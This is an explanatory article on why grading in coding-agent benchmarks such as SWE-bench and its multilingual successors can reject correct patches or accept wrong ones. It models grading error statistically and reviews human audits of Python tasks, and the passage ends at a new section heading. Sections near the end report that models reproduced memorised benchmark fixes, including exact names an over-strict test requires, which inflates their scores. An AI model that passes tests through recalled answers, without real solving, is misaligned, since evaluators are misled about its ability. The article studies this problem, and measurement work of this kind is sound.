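# Uneven test and grading quality across programming languages in coding-agent benchmarks

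## How coding benchmarks grade an agent's fix, and how grading goes wrong

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it search a software project, edit the files and run commands. Researchers compare these agents using benchmarks made from the history of real projects. The agent receives a problem that human developers once solved and writes its own solution, and a program then runs the project's tests on the result. The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench, contains only problems from Python projects. Other groups have since applied the method to other languages, including Java, Go, Rust and C++, and agents have usually scored lower on these than on Python. Part of that difference may come from the tests used for grading.

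### From a merged pull request to a task

Most open-source projects host their code on GitHub, where users report bugs and request features by filing issues. To resolve an issue, a developer opens a pull request, which proposes changes to the repository (the project's files and their history). The maintainers review it, often ask for revisions, and merge it once they are satisfied. Along with the fix, a pull request often includes new tests, which are small programs that call the changed code and check what it does.

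Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from these records. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python libraries and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed a test file. Each became a candidate task. A task consists of the issue text, the repository as it stood before the fix, and the tests that decide whether a fix counts. To obtain the tests, a script splits the pull request by file path into two patches, neither of which the agent sees. The test patch contains changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path. The reference patch, which many papers call the gold patch, contains all other changes.

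The benchmark's builders then run the tests twice with the test patch applied, adding the reference patch only for the second run. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test, and it shows that the fix changed something the developers cared about. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, and it catches new breakage. The builders drop candidates that have no fail-to-pass tests and those that will not install or run. Jimenez and colleagues also discarded tasks whose first run produced a Python error about a missing import or attribute, because such an error suggests that the tests call something by a name the developer introduced in the fix. Of the 11,407 candidates that entered this stage, 2,294 became tasks.

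Grading repeats the second run with the agent's patch in place of the reference patch. A program restores the old repository, applies the test patch and the agent's patch, runs the test files and reads the log. Every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test must appear in the log as passed. A missing test or a patch that will not apply counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so an agent's resolved rate is the share of tasks on which its patch passes all the required tests.

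SWE-bench reads test logs with a separate parser for each repository, built from hand-written text patterns and averaging 23 lines of code (*UTBoost*, 2025). Such code can be wrong, and in *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) had to regrade stored patches after correcting faults in how their grader applied patches and parsed test output.

### Two errors and four defects

Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out about the whole family of benchmarks, they have no reason to write tests that any correct solution would pass. The issue, the code and the tests also grow out of long exchanges between people, and the agent reads only part of those exchanges. The grader can therefore fail a patch that does what the issue asks (a false rejection) or pass one that does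 not (a false acceptance).

An invented example shows both. Suppose a Python library has a function `set_stock`, which records how many items a shop has on the shelf. An issue says, "`set_stock` accepts negative numbers. It should refuse them." The developer who fixed it added an error type, `NegativeStockError`, and wrote a test that calls `set_stock(-1)` and passes only if that error is raised. The name doesn't appear in the issue or in the repository before the fix.

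An agent writes a patch that raises Python's built-in `ValueError` for every number below zero. The function no longer accepts negative numbers, as the issue asked, but the test fails. This is a false rejection caused by an over-strict test, which enforces a detail of the developer's solution that a correct solution doesn't have to share.

If the developer had written a more tolerant test, it might call `set_stock(-1)` and accept any error. A second agent could then pass it by adding a check that rejects negative whole numbers but allows -0.5, or one that rejects only -1. In both cases, negative stock can still enter the system. This is a false acceptance, caused by a thin test, which exercises too little of the requested behaviour to tell a complete fix from an incomplete one.

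One line of test code can have both defects. The developer's original test tries only -1 and requires the invented name `NegativeStockError`, so it would reject the good patch above and accept a bad one that raised that error for -1 alone. A benchmark with many false rejections can therefore have false acceptances too.

An underspecified issue omits something that the tests require and the repository does not reveal. Suppose the developer also decided, during review of the pull request, that the function should refuse zero, and added a test for it. The test is a reasonable check of what the maintainers wanted. But the issue mentions only negative numbers, so an agent whose fix still accepts zero has done what the text asked and fails anyway, which is another false rejection. This defect overlaps with the over-strict test, since the issue also omits the error name. In practice, the two can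 be distinguished by what needs repair. The test for the error name should become more tolerant, whereas the issue needs another sentence stating the zero rule.

Real tasks contain both. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn in which a user reports that a function ignores one of its arguments. The test requires a deprecation warning with an exact wording, which the developers settled in a discussion the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the mathematics library SymPy whose pull request fixed three issues. The task text comes from only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The same article shows that the filter for missing names did not catch every case. A task from the code checker Pylint passed the filter even though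 its tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that exists only in the reference patch.

Names for these defects vary. In February 2026, OpenAI called over-strict tests "narrow" and tests that check functions the issue doesn't mention "wide". Its later audit renamed these categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The audit also lists misleading prompts, which point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. These affect grading in the same way as a severely underspecified issue.

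The remaining defect is flaky tests, whose results change between runs of the same code, for instance because they depend on timing, a network connection or the order in which other tests ran. If the shop library had an old test that required a save to finish within 50 milliseconds, it might sometimes fail on a busy machine, regardless of what the agent did to `set_stock`. A patch must pass every required test, so the chance of a false failure grows with the number of flaky tests. If a task has 50 pass-to-pass tests and each fails by chance once in a thousand runs, independently of the others, a perfect patch still fails about 5 percent of the time.

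Flaky tests mainly cause false rejections, but they can occasionally cause false acceptances. A test that failed by accident in the builders' first run and passed in the second looks exactly like a fail-to-pass test, even though it is unrelated to the issue. If it is the task's only fail-to-pass test, an agent could be credited with resolving the task without fixing anything.

### Why the field began with Python, and how it spread

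Jimenez and colleagues chose their libraries from the most downloaded packages on PyPI, Python's public package index, reasoning that widely used projects tend to have good documentation and working, well-ordered code. Staying within one language also limited the manual work, since they set up a working installation by hand for each release version of each library. They named the restriction to Python as a limitation and hoped to extend the procedure. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) found that early benchmarks of this kind drew almost exclusively on Python repositories.

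This procedure needs changes for compiled languages. In Python, a missing function causes an error only when the program runs, and the test that needs it fails. In a compiled language such as Rust, C++ or Java, a test file that refers to a missing function can stop the whole build, so no test gives a result. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group, therefore records "none" as a test status alongside passed, failed and skipped. A none-to-pass test gives no result before the reference patch and passes after it. Some of these tests are harmless because they only share a build with the file that broke it. Others may depend on a name the developer invented, a problem Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out in Python. *Multi-SWE-bench* also runs a project's full test suite, while SWE-bench runs only the relevant test files. The longer list of required tests makes it more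 likely that a flaky test will cause a wrong verdict.

Builders of later benchmarks knew about bad tests and handled them in different ways, which the invented `NegativeStockError` task can illustrate. For SWE-bench Verified, a reviewed selection from SWE-bench, OpenAI had three developers read each task and dropped it if any one of them flagged a serious problem, so they would probably have dropped this one. Kabir Khandpur's 2025 post on SWE-bench Multilingual describes a similar rule and gives tests that check for a specific error message as its example of what to reject. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) would have kept the task and changed its text. Its human writers add requirements and, where necessary, the class and function names that the tests expect. Dobrovolskii and colleagues would have sent the task to a repair program, which can loosen the test or add a clarification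 to the issue. Their pipeline builds on SWE-rebench V2, an automated collection whose diagnostic labels include one for tests that need names the issue doesn't mention.

Rashid, Bock and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-PolyBench* for breadth, with a fully automated evaluation. It is also one of the few benchmarks that combine Python with other languages.

| Benchmark | Languages | Tasks | Quality check | Described by |
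|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Python | 500 | Three developers review each task; any serious flag removes it | OpenAI |
| Multi-SWE-bench | Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C, C++ | 1,632 | Test runs with and without each patch; two human annotations per task, with cross-review | *Multi-SWE-bench* |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby, Rust | 300 | Manual selection of issues and manual validation of each task | Khandpur |
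| SWE-PolyBench | JavaScript (1,017), TypeScript (729), Python (199), Java (165) | 2,110 | Automated, by running tests | Rashid and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go | 1,865, of which 731 public | Human-written requirements; human review of tests; repeated runs to remove flaky ones | Deng and colleagues |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 20 languages | Large automated collection | Diagnostic quality labels | Dobrovolskii and colleagues |
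| Longtail-SWE | Clojure, Dart, Elixir, Erlang, F#, Haskell, Julia, Kotlin, Lua, OCaml, R, Scala, Swift | 202 | Language models judge and repair each task; later audit with human review | Dobrovolskii and colleagues |

Stricter filtering can make a benchmark both fairer and easier, because throwing out every task with an unclear description or a debatable test leaves mostly small, tidy fixes. Khandpur concedes this about SWE-bench Multilingual, where the median reference patch changes 10 lines. In SWE-Bench Pro, where the builders excluded trivial edits and wrote the missing information into the task, the average is 107 lines across four files.

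### Three sources of a language gap

A language subset is the set of tasks in a benchmark whose repositories are mainly in one programming language. The language gap is the difference in an agent's resolved rate between two such subsets. An agent that resolves more Python tasks than Java tasks may be better at Python, perhaps because it saw more Python in training or because, as Khandpur points out, existing agent frameworks often rely on tools made for Python. It may also have seen the answers, which would raise its Python score without any greater skill. In OpenAI's tests, every frontier model could reproduce the original fixes or details of the problem text for some of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

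A second possibility is that the Java tasks are harder. These benchmarks have no common scale of difficulty. Khandpur had no human ratings, so he used the number of lines in the reference patch, which is a rough substitute. Jiang and colleagues conclude that resolved rates from different families of benchmarks cannot be strictly compared, because the benchmarks differ in both language and repository difficulty.

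Lower scores outside Python may also be due to worse grading. If tests in other languages reject more correct patches, agents will appear weaker in those languages than they are. Thin tests have the opposite effect, raising scores by accepting incorrect patches. Human reviewers have found many defective Python tasks too, so the effect on the gap depends on whether the defects are unequal between languages, and in which direction.

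The three sources can also combine. OpenAI reports a task from the web framework Django in which the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 supplied it, apparently from memory of Django's release notes. An over-strict test does not penalize an agent that remembers the developer's solution, so the same defect could lower scores more in a language whose projects the agent knows less well. Counting the bad tests in each language is therefore not enough to estimate their effect on scores. That requires measuring grading validity, meaning how closely the grader's verdicts match whether patches are correct, separately for each language and on the patches that agents submit.

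## How unequal grading errors create a gap between languages

To see how bad tests could produce a language gap, it helps to write a benchmark score as a sum of right and wrong verdicts. Let p be the true share of an agent's patches that are correct. Let s be the share of its correct patches that the grader accepts, and f the share of its wrong patches that the grader accepts. A perfect grader has s = 1 and f = 0. Over-strict tests, underspecified issues and most flaky tests lower s, while thin tests raise f. The agent's resolved rate is then:

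observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The term s·p covers the correct patches that pass, and f·(1 − p) covers the wrong ones. If an agent has the same p in two languages, the gap between its observed rates is:

gap = p·(difference in s) + (1 − p)·(difference in f)

Suppose an agent writes correct patches for 70 percent of tasks in both Python and another language. The Python grader accepts 95 percent of correct patches (s = 0.95) and 10 percent of incorrect ones (f = 0.10), so the agent scores 69.5 percent. The other language's grader accepts only 75 percent of correct patches (s = 0.75) with the same f, so the agent scores 55.5 percent. The 14-point gap comes entirely from grading, because the agent is equally skilled in both languages.

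If the other language's tests are thin as well, so that f rises to 0.25, its score rises to 60 percent. The gap shrinks to 9.5 points even though the grader is now worse, because the extra false acceptances offset part of the score lost to false rejections. The gap between languages can therefore be small even when grading is poor.

### The gap depends on how good the agent is

With the same graders, the gap between languages differs from agent to agent. The table uses the same invented error rates and changes only p, which is equal in both languages.

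| Correct patches (p) | Python score | Other language, strict tests | Gap in points | Other language, strict and thin tests | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.0% | 23.0% | 4.0 | 35.0% | −8.0 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 42.5% | 10.0 | 50.0% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 69.5% | 55.5% | 14.0 | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| 90% | 86.5% | 68.5% | 18.0 | 70.0% | 16.5 |
| 100% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 | 75.0% | 20.0 |

As p nears 1, hardly any wrong patches are left to accept, and the gap tends to the difference in s. False rejection therefore matters more as agents improve, while false acceptance matters most for weak agents, which can even score higher in the language with the worse tests. The graders in the table produce a widening gap on their own, so a gap that widens from one generation of models to the next doesn't have to mean that the models are improving faster in Python.

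The size of the error within one language also depends on p. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same equation to language models that grade other models' answers. It shows that a score is too high when p is below f / (f + 1 − s) and too low when p is above it. This threshold is 67 percent for the invented Python grader and 29 percent for the strict grader, which is why the Python grader gives a 70 percent agent nearly the right score.

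The same number of defective tasks can also give different values of s, depending on how many of the agent's correct patches fall on them. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have tests that reject every correct patch except the developer's own, and the other 80 are graded without error. An agent writes 70 correct patches. If 14 of them are for defective tasks, the grader accepts the other 56, and s is 56/70, or 0.80. But the defective tasks may also be the vague or difficult ones, so the agent might solve only 5 of them and 65 of the others. The grader then accepts 65 of the 70 correct patches, and s is 0.93.

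### Correcting a score for grading errors

Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the strict grader above, it gives (0.555 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.70, the true value.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study gave the same kind of test to people whose HIV status was known from a better test. It detected 208 of 221 infections (s = 0.941) and gave a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people (f = 0.031). The corrected estimate is 2.4 percent, less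 than half the raw figure. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because f was estimated from only 32 people.

A coding benchmark would need its own validation study, in which someone checks whether a sample of agents' patches is correct without relying on the benchmark's tests. Reference patches can't serve as the sample because they pass by design, so the estimate of s would be close to 1 however strict the tests were. The study would also have to cover each language, since Edwards and colleagues advise estimating the error rates separately within each group unless there is reason to assume they are equal. They suggest that lack of this information may be the largest barrier to using the method.

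Correcting one language's score with another language's error rates can widen the false gap. If someone corrected the invented 55.5 percent with Python's s and f, the result would be 53.5 percent. Python's correctly adjusted score is 70 percent, so the false gap would grow from 14 to 16.5 points.

The correction divides by the difference between s and f, so it becomes unstable when they are close. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. When J is 0, the observed rate carries no information about p, and the correction is undefined. *VerifierBench* (2026), which rates programs that check agents' work, uses a version of J as its main score, and a checker that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

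Even with a decent grader, the corrected score has a wide margin of error. Suppose the other language has 300 tasks, and reviewers check 40 correct and 40 wrong patches by hand. The tests accepted 30 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones, so s = 0.75 and f = 0.10. The observed 55.5 percent has a standard error of 2.9 points from the choice of tasks alone. Dividing by s − f raises the standard error to 4.4 points, and uncertainty about s and f brings it to about 8.9. The corrected score is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 53 to 87. That interval is too wide to establish that a 14-point gap comes from grading. Lee and colleagues recommend checking a small pilot sample, then focusing the remaining checks on whichever group adds more uncertainty, which for this agent is the correct patches.

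Sometimes the correction gives an impossible result. An observed rate of 80 percent with s = 0.75 and f = 0.10 would imply that 108 percent of patches are correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points, and sets the estimate to zero whenever the observed rate falls below f. This prevents negative estimates, but as Edwards and colleagues explain, an impossible result can also mean that the error rates came from cases unlike the ones under study.

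The evaluation organisation METR (2026) already uses a simpler version of the formula above for coding agents, with f set to zero. It asked four maintainers of Python projects to judge 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human-written ones, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which raises a rate of 34 percent to 50 percent. If the maintainers also accepted one in ten of the patches they should have refused, the corrected rate would be 41 percent.

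### Why it is safer to compare agents within one language

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same tasks and the grader has the same s and f for both. The difference in their scores is:

(s − f)·(p of A − p of B)

When one grader scores two agents, the wrong patches it accepts add the same amount, f, to both scores, so f cancels in the difference. With the strict grader, agents that are truly correct on 80 and 60 percent of tasks score 62 and 49 percent. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 13, but the better agent still ranks first, as it will under any grader with s above f. Between languages, f does not cancel, because each language's score has its own s and f.

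This protection depends on the grader having the same error rates for both agents, and evidence from Python suggests that it doesn't always. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified, aimed at patches that look plausible but are wrong. Under the new tests, the leading agent fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent and from first place to fifth. The runner-up fell only from 77.4 to 65.4 percent and took the lead. If the two agents had had the same s and f as each other under each set of tests, their order would have stayed the same. The original lead was only seven tasks out of 500, though, so a small difference in error rates was enough to reverse it.

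Differences of this kind have several possible causes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that f rises with model ability on three sets of programming problems, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes are closer to correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that weaker models more often produce code that passes the standard tests but fails fuller ones, though that count also depends on how much wrong code a model writes. Both results mean that f isn't a fixed property of the tests. Nor is s, which can be higher for a model that has memorized some of the developers' fixes, the problem OpenAI found in Python.

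*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which grading errors reversed the ranking of two language models. The models answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and a third model, Mistral Large, graded the answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind. The grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09) and did better on Qwen's (0.38). Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Test suites are probably steadier graders than language models, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

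### What test theory requires of a comparison

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give a questionnaire in several countries. Scores are comparable only if the questions measure the same thing everywhere, a property called measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against judging AI systems by tests made for humans, cites the psychometrician William Meredith's definition, which requires people with the same level of the trait to have the same distribution of scores in every group. If the trait is whether a patch is correct and the groups are programming languages, this definition requires s and f to each be the same in every language.

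Researchers usually check for invariance in steps, which *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes for a European survey. First, the groups must answer the same items. Second, a one-unit rise in the trait must have the same effect on the answers in each group. Third, the answers must have the same baseline. The last two conditions correspond to the slope, s − f, and the baseline, f, in the error model, where the observed rate equals f + (s − f)·p. If two languages had equal slopes but different baselines, they would show the same advantage of one agent over another, but their scores could not be compared directly.

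*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, treats scores as not comparable across groups that answer different sets of items. Coding benchmarks fail this first requirement for comparing languages, because each language has its own tasks from its own projects.

A related check looks for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of getting the same item right. This requires many test-takers and a way to match ability across the groups, usually through anchor items that work the same way in both.

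Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, carried out this check on AI benchmarks translated between human languages. They gave school mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and general-knowledge questions in seven languages to 103. They used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages as anchors. Of the remaining items, on average 48 percent of the mathematics problems and 32 percent of the knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for each language's overall difficulty. So even direct translation often changes how hard an item is relative to the others. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the results might differ for larger ones.

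That allowance for overall difficulty limits what the method could reveal about coding benchmarks, because it detects only items that stand out from the rest of their language. If every Java test were too strict to the same degree, the anchors would also be too strict, and the method would attribute the lower scores to Java being harder. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem that matching on ability is ill-defined when the language itself affects how well a model performs.

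*Lost in Translation* (2026), a paper on social bias in language models, points out that none of the cross-language studies it reviews reports how large a difference the same procedure produces when the language stays the same. A coding-agent benchmark could add this control by splitting its Python projects into two groups and measuring the gap between their scores. If two groups of Python projects often differ by ten points, a ten-point gap between Python and Java is weak evidence about either language.

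A direct test would need parallel tasks, such as the same bug in the Python and Java versions of one library, with equivalent issue descriptions and tests. People would also have to check the submitted patches by hand to distinguish faulty Java patches from grading errors.

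## Human review of the Python tasks in SWE-bench

OpenAI has organised two large human reviews of SWE-bench's Python tasks. In 2024, annotators screened 1,699 tasks to produce SWE-bench Verified, and in 2026, engineers re-examined 138 of its 500 tasks. Both reviews counted defective tasks, not wrongly graded patches, so neither gives s or f directly. They do show how common defects are in the language where agents usually score highest, and how much the count depends on how reviewers' opinions are combined.

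### Two questions, scored from 0 to 3

OpenAI drew 1,699 tasks at random from SWE-bench and recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review them. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. The developers weren't necessarily experts in the projects, but they had time to get to know the code. Three developers scored each task independently.

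OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* contain two main questions. The first is whether an experienced engineer could attempt a solution using only the issue text and the code. The second is whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests. Annotators could see the reference patch and test patch when they answered the second question.

| Score | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear about what a solution must do | Accept every possible solution |
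| 1 | Leaves gaps, but has a sensible reading | Accept most correct solutions, but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, so it is unclear what would count as a solution | Work, but may reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

Scores of 2 and 3 count as serious defects. A 2 on the second question means that some reasonable patches might fail, not that most correct ones do.

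In the instructions, the scikit-learn task that requires an exact deprecation message is the example of an issue rated 2 with tests rated 3. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a similar case from Django, in which annotators judged the tests inadequate for checking the exact wording of a deprecation warning when the issue doesn't give that wording.

For contrast, OpenAI presents a SymPy task as a good one. The issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the new test checks that this expression gives the right result. In the annotation shown, the task scores 0 on both questions. But the new test covers no other expression, so a patch that repaired only this input might pass. The instructions don't cover that problem, so an annotator who thought the tests were too easy could report it only under "other major issues".

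The annotation therefore provides much more evidence about false rejection than about false acceptance. The four maintainers in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) read AI-written patches that had already passed the grader, so their reviews do bear on false acceptance. But they could refuse a working patch for its style, so their refusals don't give f either.

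### One flag from three annotators

For each question, OpenAI kept the worst of the three scores. It removed a task if the score it kept for either question was 2 or 3, or if an annotator had reported another major problem. Under this rule, 38.3 percent of tasks had an underspecified issue, 61.1 percent had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 68.3 percent failed the screening overall.

These three figures show that the two defects mostly affect the same tasks. At least 31 percent of tasks must have had both, and at most about 7 percent failed the screening without having their tests flagged.

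The worst-score rule produces much higher defect rates than a single annotator would. If each of three annotators independently flags 30 percent of tasks, all three pass 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and the other 66 percent get at least one flag. The defect rate would be 51 percent with two annotators, or 22 percent if at least two of the three had to flag a task. Multi-SWE-bench has two annotations per task, so its defect rates wouldn't be directly comparable with SWE-bench's even if its annotators were equally strict.

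The annotators agreed more than chance would predict, but less than one might hope. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the published annotations, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. The annotators reached 0.41 on the tests and only 0.21 or 0.24 on the issue text (the paper gives both figures).

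The defect rate for tests depends on how many annotators must flag a task. It is 61 percent if one serious flag is enough, and perhaps as little as 10 percent if all three annotators must agree. The lower figure follows from two counts. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* keeps only the tasks on which all annotators agreed, minus some apparent labelling errors, which leaves 833 for the question about tests. OpenAI's percentages imply that about 661 of the 1,699 tasks had no serious flag on their tests, so at least 172 of the 833 must have had a flag from all three annotators, or about 10 percent of the full sample.

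Oliva and colleagues also tried the method themselves on 840 tasks from other Python projects. Seven software engineering researchers spent about 880 hours on it, with two scoring each task. They met at least weekly to settle disagreements, but their agreement never reached the accepted minimum. Their agreement about the tests was highest in the week with many tasks from pydantic, a project they had already discussed in depth, and fell below zero in the week they worked on SQLGlot, which they knew less well. Reviewers who know a language's projects unevenly could therefore report different defect rates for tests that are equally good.

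OpenAI chose the strict rule because annotators easily miss problems, and it accepts that the filter was probably "overzealous". Such a filter can still let defective tasks through. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of all tasks have unfair tests, and that each annotator independently notices half of these and wrongly flags 15 percent of the sound tasks. The rule then removes 63 percent of the tasks, and almost a third of those removed are sound. Yet 17 percent of the remaining tasks are defective, because all three annotators missed the problem. So neither the share of tasks removed nor the share of remaining tasks that are defective has to be close to the true defect rate.

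Screening had a large effect on scores. GPT-4o, using the agent software that suited it best, resolved 16 percent of the original SWE-bench and 33.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified. To check whether screening had simply left easier tasks, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long annotators thought a fix would take. Scores rose within individual groups, most clearly in the two easiest. This is consistent with the removal of impossible tasks, though a group such as "15 minutes to 1 hour" is wide enough to hide some change in difficulty. Because the choice of tasks moved one model's Python score by 17 points, a comparison between a screened Python benchmark and an unscreened one in another language could show a difference of that size even if the language had no effect.

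### The audit of February 2026

An early check suggested that few defective tasks had survived the screening. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If the other unsolved tasks were invalid at the same rate, about 6 percent of the benchmark would be defective. If the rate also held for tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved, the figure would be 10 percent.

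OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (27.6 percent), choosing those that o3, one of its reasoning models, did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem the engineers flagged. OpenAI reports serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests enforced details of the developer's solution. In another 26, they checked behaviour the issue didn't mention, and the remaining seven had miscellaneous problems.

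The second check matters because many people read each task. If six reviewers each independently flagged 30 percent of tasks, 88 percent would have at least one flag. OpenAI's post does not report how many flags the second team rejected.

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to tasks that a capable model kept failing. Tests that reject correct patches cause failures, so they should be far more common in this group than in the benchmark as a whole. Comparing the figure with the defect rate in a random sample of Java or Go tasks would make Python look much worse than it is.

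Dividing the 82 defective tasks by all 500 gives a fairer figure of 16.4 percent, or 15 percent without the seven miscellaneous cases. This is a minimum because it counts the 362 unaudited tasks as sound. Some of them may have over-strict tests that o3 happened to satisfy. The count probably also misses thin tests, which let incorrect patches pass, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had failed. Yu and colleagues later used generated tests to look for thin tests.

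Even the minimum is above Brand and Denain's range, although all 500 tasks had passed the strict screening. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), which proposes an automated way to find over-strict tests, cites these audits as evidence that such tests survive human review. Reviewers also can't detect some faults just by reading the task. Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, for example because a test needs network access.

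After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after estimating, based on a later audit, that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken.

Agents' scores have since risen to a level that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the 82 tasks as extremely difficult or impossible "even for the most capable model or human". On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 97 percent. If that run covered all 500 tasks, the agent failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Perhaps the reviewers underestimated how many of the missing details a good engineer could guess. The other likely explanation is that agents have information about these projects that isn't in the issues.

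### What models remember about the Python projects

There is good evidence that models have memorised some of the answers. OpenAI tested several models for this because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. GPT-5 questioned three models about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach, while another model judged how much task-specific information they revealed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of a Django issue and the exact text pattern that the developers had used to fix it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the code changed in a fix to the astronomy library Astropy.

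GPT-5 had access to the reference patch during these conversations, so it could have revealed part of the answer. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. The post gives no figure for how many of the 500 tasks the models had memorized.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models a task's identification number and a few pieces of the issue, with no access to the repository, the reference patch or the tests. Every model showed signs of prior knowledge on more than 65 percent of tasks, and every model recalled content from the patch or information specific to the tests on more than 18 percent. The 18 percent figure is stronger evidence of memorisation, because the 65 percent also includes cases where a model named the right file or function, which it might have worked out from general knowledge of the project.

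A model that has memorized a fix can reproduce the name an over-strict test expects, such as `edit_only` in Django, and even general familiarity with a project's conventions makes such a name easier to guess. Models have many opportunities to do this on SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain point out that nearly half its tasks come from Django, that five projects supply over 80 percent, and that half the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

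Neither OpenAI nor *Schrödinger's Code Repository* compared languages, so it is still an inference that the same defect lowers an agent's score less in Python than in a less familiar language. An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a Python benchmark and a benchmark in another language both have over-strict tests in 16.4 percent of their tasks, and an agent writes working patches for 80 percent of the tasks in each. On the defective tasks, a working patch passes only if it also uses the names the developer chose. The agent uses those names 60 percent of the time in Python and 10 percent of the time in the other language.

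All the agent's working patches for the sound tasks pass, which gives it 66.9 points in each language. The defective tasks add 7.9 points in Python and 1.3 in the other language. The final scores are 74.8 and 68.2 percent, a gap of 6.6 points, even though the two benchmarks have equally good tests and the agent is equally skilled in both languages. If the agent always knew the names in Python and never knew them in the other language, the gap would be 13.1 points.

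In the error model, remembering the names raises s for Python. Remembering the whole fix also raises p, because the agent then submits correct patches for problems it couldn't otherwise solve. Both increases raise the Python score, but only the increase in s is a grading error, and better tests would remove only that part of the advantage.

The assumption that agents know projects in other languages less well is also uncertain. Popular Java and Rust projects are public too, and models have probably trained on many of them. When OpenAI tested SWE-Bench Pro for memorised answers, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch. But SWE-Bench Pro also contains Python tasks, so this comparison between benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of language. To separate the effects, reviewers could mark the over-strict tasks in each language without seeing any agent's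 results, then compare how often the same agent passes them.

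## Human review of tasks in other languages

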